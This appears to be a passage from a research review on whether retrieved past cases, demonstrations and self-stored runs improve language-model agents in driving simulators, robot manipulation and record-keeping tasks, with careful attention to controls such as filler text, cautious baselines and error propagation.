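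Other experiments find effects of prompt length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer prompts can lower performance even when they contain nothing distracting. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) compared worked examples for text classification with random text of the same length, and attributed 79% of the change in one model's internal activity to length alone.

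Newer models handle filler text better on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions, and GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four question sets. Accuracy on some questions changed much more. On one set, overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points but fell by 10 points on the tenth of the questions that the text hurt most. For GPT-5.4, the drop on the worst tenth was 26 points. Longer reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. A filler test is therefore still worth running with a strong model, particularly in driving, where one changed decision can cause a crash.

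Jia and Li's simplest addition, a sentence of about 15 tokens telling the model to drive defensively and slow down when uncertain, was also the most effective at preventing collisions. It raised the collision-free rate to 98%, and the model slowed down in 99.9% of its decisions. A script that always slows down, without a language model, also scored 98%. A script that always kept going crashed in every run, and a ten-line program designed to keep a safe gap avoided collisions in 40% of runs.

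### Why collision counts mislead

On this merge, then, a driver can avoid a collision on nearly every drive without looking at the traffic. The safe-and-swift score is meant to exclude such driving by requiring a mean speed of at least 21.8 metres per second, which is 90% of the baseline's 24.2. The script that always slows down averages 21.0, below the minimum. Of the 80 collision-free drives with filler, 51 were too slow or ran out of time.

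The DiLu-style cases look much better by this measure. On the first warm-up set, all 67 of their collision-free drives were also fast enough, compared with 40 for the baseline and 29 for filler. The cases made the driving both safer and slightly faster, which neither filler nor the cautionary sentence did. Some of that speed came from following other cars more closely than in the other versions that usually avoided a crash.

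A drive can be safe and swift only if it is collision-free, so the DiLu-style memory can have scored at most 37% on any of the other nine sets, below the baseline's 40%. TG-Mem can have scored at most 48%, and only on its best remaining set.

Cautious driving also complicates other published comparisons, so a success rate means little without the speed and decision frequency. Chen and colleagues report results for three styles of PADriver, a driving agent trained to suit different preferences. On a four-lane motorway, the slow style completed 97% of runs at 18.5 metres per second, the normal style 83% at 20.1 and the fast style 57% at 24.1. Their table also gives DiLu a success rate of 93%, well above the 70% that Wen and colleagues reported, but it averaged only 12.9 metres per second and made ten decisions a second instead of one.

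### A rulebook from the same practice drives

In tic-tac-toe, most of the improvement came from general rules rather than individual moves. Jia and Li tried a similar approach in driving and had a model condense each warm-up set into at most eight rules. They included the same rules in the prompt at every decision instead of searching for similar cases, which removed the risk of retrieving a badly matched one.

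On the first five warm-up sets, this gave collision-free rates of 97% to 98%, and the rulebook seemed to have solved the problem of variation between stores. Jia and Li then tested it on the other five sets, having said beforehand that a score below the best filler's 80% on any of them would refute the idea. The scores were 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23%. Four were below 80%, and three were below the baseline.

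Good rulebooks differed from bad ones mostly in how much they made the car brake. Across the ten sets, the share of "slow down" among the first five actions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the collision-free rate. In the best rulebooks, this share was 78% to 100%, and they scored zero on the safe-and-swift measure because the car drove just like the script that always slows down. Condensing the experience had removed the randomness of the search, but eight drives could still produce either cautious or reckless rules, which the model then followed at every step.

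### What to store and how to search for it

A developer could simplify two parts of the DiLu-style memory. Curation selects which experiences go into the store. The encoder matches scenes by meaning, and a simpler match on shared words could replace it. Jia and Li changed one part at a time on the merge and on a second task, in which the car follows another that either drives steadily or repeatedly brakes hard and speeds up again.

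The table shows success at the merge over 100 runs with the first warm-up set, and success behind the stop-and-go car over 20 runs with each of three warm-up sets.

| Version of the memory | Merge | Stop-and-go car |
|---|---|---|
| Curated, matched by meaning | 67% | 95%, 80%, 10% |
| Not curated, matched by meaning | 49% | 100%, 100%, 70% |
| Curated, matched by shared words | 65% | 0%, 0%, 15% |

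The merge needed curation but not the encoder, while following the stop-and-go car needed the encoder but not curation. This is probably because following the car depends on retrieving the right case at the right moment. When the car ahead brakes, the rising closing speed appears in the scene description, and a precise search finds a stored lesson about slowing down. At the merge, nearly any advice to brake early helps, so the overall mix of lessons in the store matters more than which one the search returns.

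The stop-and-go task also produced the largest gain from memory in the study. The baseline succeeded in 45% of runs, compared with 95% for the full DiLu-style memory on its best warm-up set. Jia and Li had expected TG-Mem to do well because it records changes over time, but it succeeded in only 10% of runs. It matches situations by broad types of object and relation, so it misses the exact speeds that matter here. The DiLu-style memory's success rate fell from 95% to 5% when the car ahead braked and sped up in a faster rhythm, and to zero when the starting gap was larger. A shorter filler passage scored 80%, but 20 runs are too few to distinguish that from 95%.

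### Two warning taps on the brake

Jia and Li designed a final test that, in principle, only a driver with some memory could pass. The car ahead either drives harmlessly or taps its brakes twice and then brakes hard. Just before the hard braking, the scene looks the same in both cases, so only the earlier taps reveal the danger. To pass, the driver must avoid a collision and cover enough distance, so it can't crawl along for the whole run. A scripted driver that knows which kind of car is ahead passes every time.

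None of the language-model versions passed any of the 20 dangerous runs. With the first warm-up set of eight practice drives, the version with DiLu-style memory crashed in every dangerous run and passed every harmless one. With the second set, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time in both kinds of run. Changing the practice drives made the model more cautious but did not teach it to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones.

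Jia and Li also tried putting the last four scenes in gpt-4o-mini's prompt without retrieval, so the prompt included both brake taps when the hard braking began. The model survived all 20 dangerous runs but was too slow in every one, and it passed only nine of the 20 harmless runs. In the heated office, a few recent steps were the most useful part of the prompt. Here they made the model more cautious in general, but it did not use the taps to decide when caution was necessary, which a perfect search would not have fixed.

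### Faster decisions and stronger models

The effect of memory also depends on how often the model decides. In an exploratory test with 20 runs per setting, DiLu-style cases raised the collision-free rate by 40 points at one decision every two seconds and by 16 points at one a second, but lowered it by 30 points at three a second. The 16-point gain came from the favourable first warm-up set, so other sets might show a different pattern. Jia and Li don't explain why the effect reversed. A store that helps at one frequency could therefore cause crashes when a developer speeds up the same controller.

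Memory had little room to improve the results of Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model. Every version avoided collisions in at least 90% of merges, and the model handled the stop-and-go car in all 20 runs without memory. TG-Mem lowered that to 60%, and filler also lowered it. With Mistral-Small-24B, the stop-and-go success rate was 80% without memory, 75% with either retrieval memory and 95% with filler.

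Jia and Li also rebuilt the starting positions of 54 risky cut-ins that a drone had recorded on German motorways. They used 14 for practice and 40 for testing. Without memory, gpt-4o-mini avoided a collision in 87.5% of the tests. With the various memories, it did so in 77.5% to 82.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. With a stronger model, TG-Mem had a lead that was not statistically significant, and Jia and Li had enlarged the test after noticing the lead.

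These results come from a model that drives poorly in a simple simulator. It gets exact measurements and chooses among five actions, and a merge takes about 15 seconds. Jia and Li say that memory could work differently in richer simulators or with better models, and the tests with Llama and Mistral are too easy to show whether it does. Their negative average therefore doesn't predict how memory would affect current systems. The methodological concern is more likely to apply elsewhere, because any study that builds one store and reports one gain could have drawn a lucky set of drives.

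### Consulting a past case only when risk rises

A more recent system avoids putting cases into every prompt. *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is far stronger than gpt-4o-mini, in the same simulator. The model first chooses an action using only the current scene and the two before it. If the estimated risk from a nearby car reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program searches the store for a case of the same scenario type with the greatest danger in the same direction. The program shows the model this case and asks it to decide again only if the case recommends a different action.

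Each case records more than one outcome. After a practice drive with a collision, XMind goes back to the last moment when the car could have avoided it. The simulator then tries every available action under four versions of the surrounding traffic, continuing the drive in two ways each time. An action counts as recoverable if, in every version, at least one continuation avoids a crash. It counts as dangerous if, in at least half of the versions, both continuations end in a crash. XMind stores a moment only if it offers both kinds of action, so that the choice made a difference.

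Among the recoverable actions, the case recommends the one with the highest value of

$$p(a) - 0.5\,r(a)$$

where *p* measures the distance covered and *r* the risk along the way, each averaged over the four versions of the traffic. Suppose braking has *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, while a lane change has *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6. Braking scores 0.4 and the lane change scores 0.5, so the case recommends changing lane. Unlike the best of Jia and Li's rulebooks, this formula does not automatically favour slowing down.

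In one recorded situation, the model first chose to slow down behind a dangerous car. The retrieved case involved a similar threat from the front. Slowing down had always led to a crash there, and only moving right had avoided one in all four versions of the traffic. Given this case, the model changed its decision and moved right.

The table shows the share of runs completed without a collision and the mean speed, on motorways that differ in number of lanes and traffic density. KoMA is another driving agent with a memory, here in its single-car version.

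| System | Four lanes, density 2.5 | Five lanes, density 2.5 | Five lanes, density 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 70.0%, 13.0 m/s | 73.3%, 15.2 m/s | 46.7%, 13.3 m/s |
| KoMA | 73.3%, 13.8 m/s | 66.7%, 15.8 m/s | 60.0%, 14.9 m/s |
| RESPOND | 86.7%, 12.3 m/s | 83.3%, 12.9 m/s | 76.7%, 10.6 m/s |
| XMind | 93.3%, 10.7 m/s | 90.0%, 11.7 m/s | 83.3%, 11.0 m/s |

XMind had the fewest collisions in all three settings. In each, it crashed in about six fewer runs out of 90 than RESPOND, a difference too small to rule out chance in any single setting but more convincing across all three. XMind was also the slowest system in the first two settings, so caution may explain part of its lead. In the densest traffic, it drove slightly faster than RESPOND and crashed less often, but its successful runs came closer to a collision, averaging 4.4 seconds from one at their closest point, compared with 5.7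 for RESPOND.

The comparison with no memory is a better test of the retrieved cases. In the densest setting, GPT-6 Astra completed 50.0% of runs with only the current scene. Adding the two previous scenes raised this to 66.7%, and adding retrieved cases raised it to 83.3%. So even a strong model had plenty of room to improve, and recent history accounted for about half of the gain.

Guo and colleagues did not include the controls that overturned the early result in Jia and Li's study. They report no test with filler of matching length, no test with only a cautionary sentence, and no repeated tests with different samples of practice drives. XMind also gives the model a second chance to decide, but they did not test a second chance without a case. They also did not test retrieval at every step, so the results do not show whether the cases are useful because XMind waits for risk to rise.

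Some of their other comparisons do suggest that the content of the cases matters. The model completed 73.3% of runs when the search used text alone, ten points fewer than when it used both text and the layout of risks, even though the model saw a case and had a second chance in both versions. The rate was 78.9% when the recommended action came from the model's own reflection on the practice drive instead of the simulator's tests. Filling the store with drives from the same kind of traffic as the test raised the rate to 90.0%. Guo and colleagues give no speeds for these versions, so slower driving could still explain some of the differences.

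They also tested single decisions at moments from three collections of real recorded drives, using 30 cases that came entirely from the simulator. Compared with what the human driver had done, the model's decisions lowered the average peak estimated risk by 1.7% without the cases and 3.6% with them in one collection, and by 7.4% and 9.1% in another. In the third collection, which consisted of sudden braking in extreme situations, the reduction was slightly smaller with the cases (1.8%) than without them (2.0%). There, the retrieved cases led the model to change lanes twice and, once, to keep going when it had first decided to slow down.

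## Robot arms given earlier demonstrations

In robotics, a stored case is usually a demonstration, a trajectory in which a person or an expert program completed the task. It shows an order of steps, such as passing an object from one gripper to the other, but also records positions that suited one arrangement of objects. A good controller would copy the steps and work out new positions. GPT-6 Astra, the model in the XMind driving tests, seems better at copying the steps than at working out the positions.

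### One demonstration for each task

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot on RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks such as stacking bowls, plugging in a charger and pouring balls into a vase. At each decision, the model received images from three cameras and the measured position of both arms, then chose a position, angle and opening for either gripper. Planning software moved the arm towards that target for at most 0.8 seconds before the model's next decision. Each attempt earned 0 to 100 points, with partial credit on many tasks.

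The team had one successful expert demonstration per task. A program looked it up by the task's name, so it could not return a demonstration of the wrong task. One version of the prompt included the demonstration as 16 still images (keyframes) without the commands. Another described it in about 16,000 characters of text, listing the positions of both arms, the commands and their results. In both versions, the team told the model that the demonstration came from a different episode, and instructed it to follow the order and geometry without copying the coordinates.

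The scores below come from 111 episodes covering all 42 tasks, with four layouts for each of the 23 tasks whose scores varied most. The behaviour counts come from 42 of those episodes, one per task, whose videos and logs a second model reviewed.

| | No demonstration | Keyframes | Text trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 38.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 |
| Score on precision tasks | 25.0 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
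| Score on memory tasks | 49.6 | 70.0 | 55.4 |
| Dropped objects | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Handovers by way of the table | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Collisions between the arms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasps that closed on nothing | 47 | 50 | 53 |
| Cost per episode | $4.94 | $5.11 | $5.84 |

Neither demonstration clearly changed the overall score. Wang and colleagues ran each version once, and they estimate that differences in layout give the score a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The model's behaviour changed more. With a demonstration, it dropped fewer objects and its arms stopped hitting each other, but it closed the gripper on nothing slightly more often. This would make sense if the order of steps carried over to a new layout but the exact place to grasp did not. The low precision score with the text trajectory also fits this explanation, although it comes from a few tasks and the experiment did not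 test the cause.

Information about the current scene helped more than earlier demonstrations. When the team added estimated distances for each part of the camera images, empty grasps fell from 41 to 16. The overall score rose from 39.8 to 42.4, then to 50.3 when the model could also calculate positions with code and make unlimited decisions. Similarly, in the heated office, GPT-4 gained more from its own last few steps than from experts' records of other buildings.

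Condensing experience into a small library of operations worked no better than supplying demonstrations. A program wrote and revised the library, which covered grasping, carrying and placing objects, over five rounds of practice. With the library, GPT-6 Astra had only 33 empty grasps, but its overall score was 37.0.

### The tile that needed two hands

In one RoboDojo task, a demonstration improved the plan but not the result. The robot has to flip a game tile and add it to the end of a row. A single arm cannot reach the angle needed for the flip and still place the tile properly. Without a demonstration, GPT-6 Astra never passed the tile to the other arm.

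With either kind of demonstration, one arm flipped the tile and set it down in the middle of the table, and the other carried it to the row. This is impressive in the text version, where the only sign of the handover is that the left gripper opens at certain coordinates and the right gripper later closes at the same ones.

The last step went wrong in both runs. In the demonstration, the gripper holds the tile upright to push it into the row. GPT-6 Astra did not copy that grip, knocked the row over and scored 0, the same as without a demonstration. Wang and colleagues do not explain why it copied one step but not the other. The upright grip may have been easy to overlook, since it is a small detail in a picture and a few angles in a text of 40 stages.

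### Other tests of GPT-6 Astra disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, found a larger loss on 34 of the same tasks. They tried ten layouts of each task, and any demonstration came from a different layout. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.9% of 340 attempts without a demonstration, 17.9% with a demonstration given as images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with one given as a text description. If the attempts were independent, chance could explain the five-point drop but is unlikely to explain the ten-point one.

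The demonstrations almost never helped with tasks the model could not already do. On the 15 tasks where it had failed every attempt without a demonstration, the images produced two successes in 150 attempts and the text produced none. The losses came from the other 19 tasks, where the model had sometimes succeeded without one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may already understand the task but lack the precision to carry it out, so a demonstration adds little, or that it may copy positions from the other layout. Their experiment can't separate these explanations from the effects of a longer prompt or ordinary variation between runs. Text did worse than images, as it did for Wang and colleagues, but here the images also came with positions, so copied coordinates can't be the whole reason for the gap.

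*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports the opposite effect. Across nine families of tasks, demonstrations raised GPT-6 Astra's successes from 4 of 36 scenes (11.1%) to 18 (50.0%). Eight of the nine families improved. A task with two mugs went from 0% to 100%, while a task of storing packages stayed at 0%. The paper suggests that the demonstrations helped the model choose how to angle its grip and what order to move things in. That may be why the mug task improved so much, but it does not explain why Zhang and colleagues saw so little improvement on tasks that started at zero. No experiment has yet given the model the same demonstrations on both sets of tasks.

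### Models trained to produce movements

GPT-6 Astra is a general model that can also control a robot, but most work on retrieved demonstrations uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it on large collections of recorded robot movements. These models can be far more precise than GPT-6 Astra. On the tile task, it failed all 50 attempts in tests by Zhang and colleagues, while the top trained model on the public leaderboard succeeded 90% of the time.

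A method called RICL gives a vision-language-action model additional training to use demonstrations, which such models do not do automatically. During this training, the model predicts each movement with retrieved demonstrations in its input. The weights then stay fixed, and users can add demonstrations of new tasks to the store.

In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare ways of choosing demonstrations. They trained one model on 20 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, then tested it on 25 other tasks with ten starting scenes each. The store held 20 expert demonstrations of each test task. At every step, a program retrieved four moments from the store, each with its images, instruction, arm position and the expert's next movements.

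Only the retrieval key changed, and it was either the image from the top camera, that image plus the arm's position, or features from inside the vision-language-action model. As a control, the program also picked moments at random.

| Retrieval key | Success | Ranking score (NDCG) | Same task, from expert's states | Same task, from robot's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 40.0% | 0.746 | 87.2% | 51.8% |
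| Image and arm position | 36.8% | 0.790 | 87.9% | 48.9% |
| Model's own features | 40.4% | 0.728 | 83.1% | 38.7% |
| Random choice | 26.0% | 0.020 | 4.0% | 4.1% |

No key was clearly best, because the success rates of the three real keys are too close to separate over 250 attempts each. Their advantage over random choice is also less certain than it looks, because it varied so much between tasks. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 2.8 to 26.0 points for the model's own features and includes zero for the other two keys.

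The 26% success rate with random moments is surprisingly high, given that only about one in 25 came from the right task. Perhaps almost any demonstration helps a little, or perhaps the model can ignore poor ones. Because the experiment had no baseline without memory, we can't tell which explanation is right, or whether retrieval helped at all. Liu and colleagues also kept only tasks on which the image key had succeeded at least once in ten trial runs, which gives that key a small advantage.

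### Good retrieval scores and mediocre control

Developers often judge a retrieval system by checking whether it returns the right cases, since this takes much less effort than running a robot. Liu and colleagues tested whether two such checks predict the robot's success. The first is the share of retrieved moments that come from the same task. The second is a ranking score called NDCG, which also depends on the expert's next movements.

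To calculate the ranking score, they start from a moment in an expert demonstration that is not in the store. A retrieved moment from another task has a relevance of 0. Among moments from the right task, relevance runs from 1, when the next movements are the closest match in the store, down to 0 for the worst match. The four retrieved moments then count for less the further down the list they come:

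$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\text{rel}_j}{\log_2(j+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{best possible DCG}}$$

Suppose the moments ranked first and third have a relevance of almost 1, and the other two come from different tasks. The sum is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With four excellent matches, it would be 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43 = 2.56, so the score is 1.5/2.56, or about 0.59.

The key with the highest ranking score, which combined the image with the arm's position, had the lowest success rate of the three. The model's own features had the lowest ranking score and the highest success rate. The success rates differ by less than their uncertainty, so these results don't show that better retrieval makes control worse. The ranking score did distinguish random choice from a real search, but it could not pick the best of three reasonable keys, which is what a developer would most want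 to use it for.

Part of the problem is that the check uses the expert's situations. The image key retrieved the right task 87.2% of the time from those situations, but only 51.8% of the time from situations the robot reached on its own. A robot that has drifted to one side or nudged an object may see a scene that doesn't look much like any successful demonstration. A retrieval test should therefore use situations from the robot's own runs, including the failed ones.

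### Demonstrations of a different task

The robot sometimes succeeded even when the search returned demonstrations of other tasks. In one successful run, it had to pick up a carton of milk and put it in a basket. The search mostly returned demonstrations with alphabet soup, then tomato sauce, then soup in another scene, and returned the milk only towards the end. Reaching for an object and carrying it to a basket takes much the same movement in each of these tasks. When the task was to turn on a stove, the robot succeeded every time, although the search kept returning demonstrations of a longer task in which the robot turns on the stove and then puts a frying pan on it.

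A riskier pair of tasks used the same black bowl and cabinet, but one required putting the bowl in the bottom drawer and the other on top of the cabinet. The search often confused the two tasks. The robot still completed runs of both, so the instruction or the current images must sometimes have outweighed the destination in the retrieved demonstration. These selected examples show that a demonstration of another task can be harmless or useful, but Liu and colleagues do not count how often such a mix-up caused a failure.

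A system can retrieve a demonstration of the right task but from the wrong stage. For example, a gripper above a peg looks much the same just before it lowers a ring as just after it releases it, but the next movement is different. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to estimate how far a task has progressed, and retrieved the demonstration segment at the closest stage. They tested this method on a real two-armed robot with eight tasks that the controller had not seen in training, making ten attempts at each task with ten stored demonstrations of it.

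| Demonstration segment in the input | Success on unseen tasks | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 28.9% |
| Most similar image | 15.0% | 42.1% |
| Closest stage of the task | 23.8% | 55.5% |
| Both measures combined | 21.2% | 47.8% |

Unlike the LIBERO test, this one has a baseline without retrieval, which received the same amount of extra training. The robot succeeded in 19 of 80 attempts with retrieval by stage, compared with 12 with retrieval by image similarity and 5 without retrieval. The difference between 19 and 12 could be chance, but the robot also got noticeably further through the tasks with retrieval by stage. Adding image similarity to the measure of progress did not help. Macesanu and colleagues had changed the background and the irrelevant objects since recording the demonstrations, which alters the images but not the stage of the task.

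They also found that copying a demonstration too literally lowers the success rate. The original RICL method mixes the movement that the model predicts with the movement in the retrieved demonstration, and on this robot it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. Without the mixing step, the same method achieved the 15.0% in the table. If a cup stands ten centimetres to the left of where it was in the demonstration, any share of the old movement pulls the gripper away from it.

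### Correcting a retrieved movement

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, also built their controller around the retrieved movement, but trained it to predict the necessary correction:

$$\hat a = a_{\text{retrieved}} + \Delta a$$

*a* with the subscript is the movement in the demonstration, Δ*a* is the learned correction, and *â* is the movement the robot makes. The demonstrations for new tasks were recordings of human hands, which are quicker to make than recordings of a person steering the robot. The correction therefore has to account for the difference between a hand and a gripper as well as changes in the scene.

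For the real-robot test, the team trained the controller on one task, opening a cabinet, with 25 pairs of human and robot demonstrations. They then froze its weights and added ten human-hand demonstrations of each of two new tasks to the store. Without retrieval, the robot tended to repeat the cabinet-opening movement whatever the task. In ten attempts at each task, it put a bottle in a plastic box once and never closed the cabinet. With retrieval, it succeeded eight times out of ten with the bottle and three times out of ten with the cabinet. The bottle result is a convincing improvement, but the evidence for the cabinet task is weaker.

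In simulation, plain copying produced most of the gain from retrieval on unseen tasks. On five unseen two-armed tasks, a controller without retrieval succeeded 4.0% of the time. Replaying the movements of the nearest demonstration, which came from a different type of robot arm, succeeded 26.0% of the time, and the trained controller, which corrects the retrieved movements, reached 31.5%. On the five tasks used in training, replaying did worse than the controller without retrieval (25.5% against 32.5%), and correcting the retrieved movements did best at 43.5%. The correction seems to help most on tasks the controller was trained on.

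Following a demonstration too closely was also a common way to fail. In a simpler simulation, the controller pushed a T-shaped block to various angles, most of which it had not practised. In 25 of the 35 failed runs that Park and colleagues examined, the controller moved the block but never finished the push. In the other ten, it barely moved the block. At the angles furthest from its training, the controller attended more to the retrieved movement in failed runs than in successful ones. At angles nearer to its training, it mostly attended less to the retrieved movement in failed runs.

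The team then blocked the controller's access to the retrieved movement at one layer of the network. Eight of the 35 runs that had failed now succeeded, but 14 of 35 that had succeeded now failed. Park and colleagues do not report repeating the same runs without the block, so ordinary variation may account for some of these changes. If the pattern holds, a developer cannot fix over-reliance by reducing the controller's use of retrieved movements in every run, because some runs that would have succeeded would then fail.

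Park and colleagues trained their controller on many examples that paired a retrieved movement with the movement the robot should make instead. GPT-6 Astra had no such training. It read its demonstrations in an ordinary prompt and had to work out which details to keep. Demonstrations can therefore help a robot whose controller is trained to use them, even though GPT-6 Astra didn't benefit from them in two of the three tests. The trained controller's success doesn't show that pasting demonstrations into a prompt will work. Developers can similarly train text agents to use retrieved runs.

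### Showing how to recover

Like the expert heating records, successful demonstrations may contain few recoveries from mistakes. Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, tried to fill that gap with corrective segments, which are short recordings that start with a small error, such as a gripper to one side of a cube, and show the correction.

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 each controlled a real robot arm, with five successful human demonstrations of the task in context. The four tasks were operating a claw machine, stacking cups, folding a cloth and closing a lid. Each model had ten attempts at each task, and an attempt failed if it took more than an hour.

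Closing the lid needed the most precise contact. With the five demonstrations alone, GPT-6 Astra succeeded twice in ten attempts and Fable 5 never did. After the team added 16 corrective segments, GPT-6 Astra succeeded five times and Fable 5 twice. On the cups, GPT-6 Astra's successes rose from eight to ten after the team added eight corrective segments.

Each of these gains is small enough to be chance, though all are in the same direction. The corrective version also contained more examples, and Kim and colleagues did not compare it with a version that had the same number of extra segments from smooth, successful runs, so the gains could come from the extra material rather than the corrections. Kim and colleagues also did not test the models without demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how much the original five contributed.

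## Agents that store and reuse their own runs

Demonstrations are only available if someone records them, which doesn't happen for most jobs. An agent can instead build its own store by saving each task it attempts and retrieving those records later. This creates a feedback loop that a store of human demonstrations doesn't have, because the agent's output on one task becomes an in-context example for a later one. If that example leads the agent to make a mistake, the mistake also goes into the store.

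An invented example shows how the loop can raise the error rate. Suppose an agent fails 20% of tasks when the retrieved case is correct and 60% when the retrieved case is wrong. If a share *p* of the store is wrong, the agent's error rate is

$$e = 0.2\,(1-p) + 0.6\,p = 0.2 + 0.4\,p$$

The damage from saving wrong runs depends on how many enter the store and how closely the agent follows them. With a store of correct records, the agent fails 20% of the time, so if it saves every run, 20% of the new records are wrong. Tasks that draw on those records fail 28% of the time, the next round fails 31%, and the rate settles at one third. A filter that keeps every correct run and discards three quarters of the wrong ones would hold the rate at about 23%. But if the agent copied every wrong record it saw, raising its failure rate on those records from 60% to 100%, the overall failure rate would climb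 towards 100%.

### Four ways to fill a store

Xiong and colleagues measured both in three agents that ran mainly on GPT-4o mini. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code. Another reads a description of a car and its surroundings and predicts the path the car should take over the next few seconds. The third assigns network traffic to one of 34 categories, most of them types of attack. A mistake can affect later tasks only through the store, because none of these tasks is closed-loop control. A badly predicted path, for example, does not change the next traffic scene.

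Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and worked through its tasks in order, following one of four rules for storing its runs. It added no runs, every run, only the runs that a language model approved, or only the runs that matched the known answer. For driving, a run matched if its path was within 2.5 metres of the recorded one on average. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

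| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Filter by language model | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Filter by ground truth | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Two agents did worse when they stored every run than when they stored no new runs, and the third did about the same. Filtering runs by ground truth worked best for all three, though the gain on network attacks over 1,200 tasks was small enough that chance could account for some of it.

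With the language model's filter, accuracy on health records nearly doubled, even though more than half of the new runs it let in must have been wrong. It let in about 1,780, while the agent answered only about 720 of roughly 2,300 questions correctly. For this agent, the filter was just the model's own signal that it had finished the task, so it may have helped mainly by keeping out runs that broke off, which would be the least useful examples. The driving agent did worse with its model filter than with the fixed store. Its original 180 records held correct paths, so adding approved but mediocre ones lowered the quality of the collection.

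The table has no baseline without memory, so it compares ways of filling a store but does not show what retrieval itself contributes. Most working systems also lack the known answers that the best filter relied on, except on tasks where a program can check the result, such as code that must pass tests.

### Do similar outputs prove copying?

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to experience-following, the tendency of outputs to resemble the stored outputs of similar cases. They measured it with one similarity score for inputs and another for outputs, choosing different scores for each agent.

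For health records, the input score is the highest cosine similarity between the question and any retrieved question. The output score comes from a plagiarism detector for computer code, which compares the agent's program with the one in the closest record. For network traffic, the input score averages the relative differences between the measured features, and the output score compares encodings of the two answers. For driving, the output score is

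$$\text{similarity} = \exp\left(-\lVert \mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{v}_2 \rVert^2\right)$$

where the two vectors describe paths. Identical paths score 1, paths at a distance of 1 score 0.37, and paths at a distance of 2 score only 0.02. The paper's appendix describes the two paths as the agent's prediction and the ground truth. Taken literally, that would measure how accurate the prediction was and not how closely it followed the retrieved case, although this may be a slip in the wording.

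As the stores grew, retrieved inputs became more similar to the current task, and outputs became more similar too. The driving agent with the fixed store scored low on both kinds of similarity. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

This correlation doesn't prove that the agents copied, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Questions about the latest blood test of two different patients need almost identical code, and an agent with no memory would write almost identical code for both. Xiong and colleagues also plot running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, and two averages can rise together just because the store is filling up. To show copying, an experimenter has to change the stored output and keep the input the same, as Yao and colleagues did when they flipped the labels on past rulings.

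### Correct outputs in the same records

Another of Xiong and colleagues' experiments comes close to that. They gave the driving agent the same retrieved records as before, but replaced the path in each with the correct one. The retrieved situations were the same in both versions, so any difference in performance had to come from the stored outputs.

Under every rule for adding records, agents immediately did worse with their stored paths than with correct ones. The gap kept widening for the agent that stored everything and the one that used the language model as a filter. The same matches gave better results once their paths were correct, so most of what these agents lost came from bad paths in the store. With correct paths, storing everything worked about as well as using the smaller store filtered by the language model, which suggests that the store's size did little harm.

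Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. A wrong output in a record influences the current output, which the agent then stores, so the error can reach tasks that never retrieved the original record. They also added random noise to the paths in the initial store and stopped the agent from adding records. Performance fell quickly, within 500 tasks. Together, the two tests are much better evidence than the correlation that stored outputs affect behaviour, but they don't show that the agent follows a case more closely when the match is better.

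With the ground-truth filter, the agent started behind an otherwise identical agent that used corrected paths, but it caught up and moved ahead after about 2,000 tasks, near the end of the run. This seems odd, because its examples were imperfect and the other agent's were correct. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that human drivers react to things the prompt leaves out, so their recorded paths look arbitrary to the model, while the model's own good paths follow from information it will have again.

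### Deleting records by their later results

Runs that seem correct can still give an agent little help on later tasks or mislead it, which Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. These records, some of which are mismatched cases, look like good matches for the current task, but their outputs are quite different from what the agent ends up producing.

Checking a run when it enters the store cannot reveal this problem. The results of the tasks that later retrieve it can, and they cost nothing extra if the system scores its tasks anyway. The history-based rule deletes record *i* if

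$$f_i > n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i} u_{i,m} \le \beta$$

Here *fᵢ* is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, and *uᵢ,ₘ* is the score on the *m*-th of those tasks. Once the agent has retrieved a record more than *n* times, the system deletes it if the average score on those tasks is too low. Xiong and colleagues set *n* to 5, and for health records with ground-truth scores they set the threshold β to 0.7. If the agent retrieved a record ten times and answered correctly six times, the record averages 0.6 and the system deletes it.

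The same evaluator decided what to add and what to delete.

| Evaluator | Deletion | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Ground truth | History-based | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Language model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model | History-based | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

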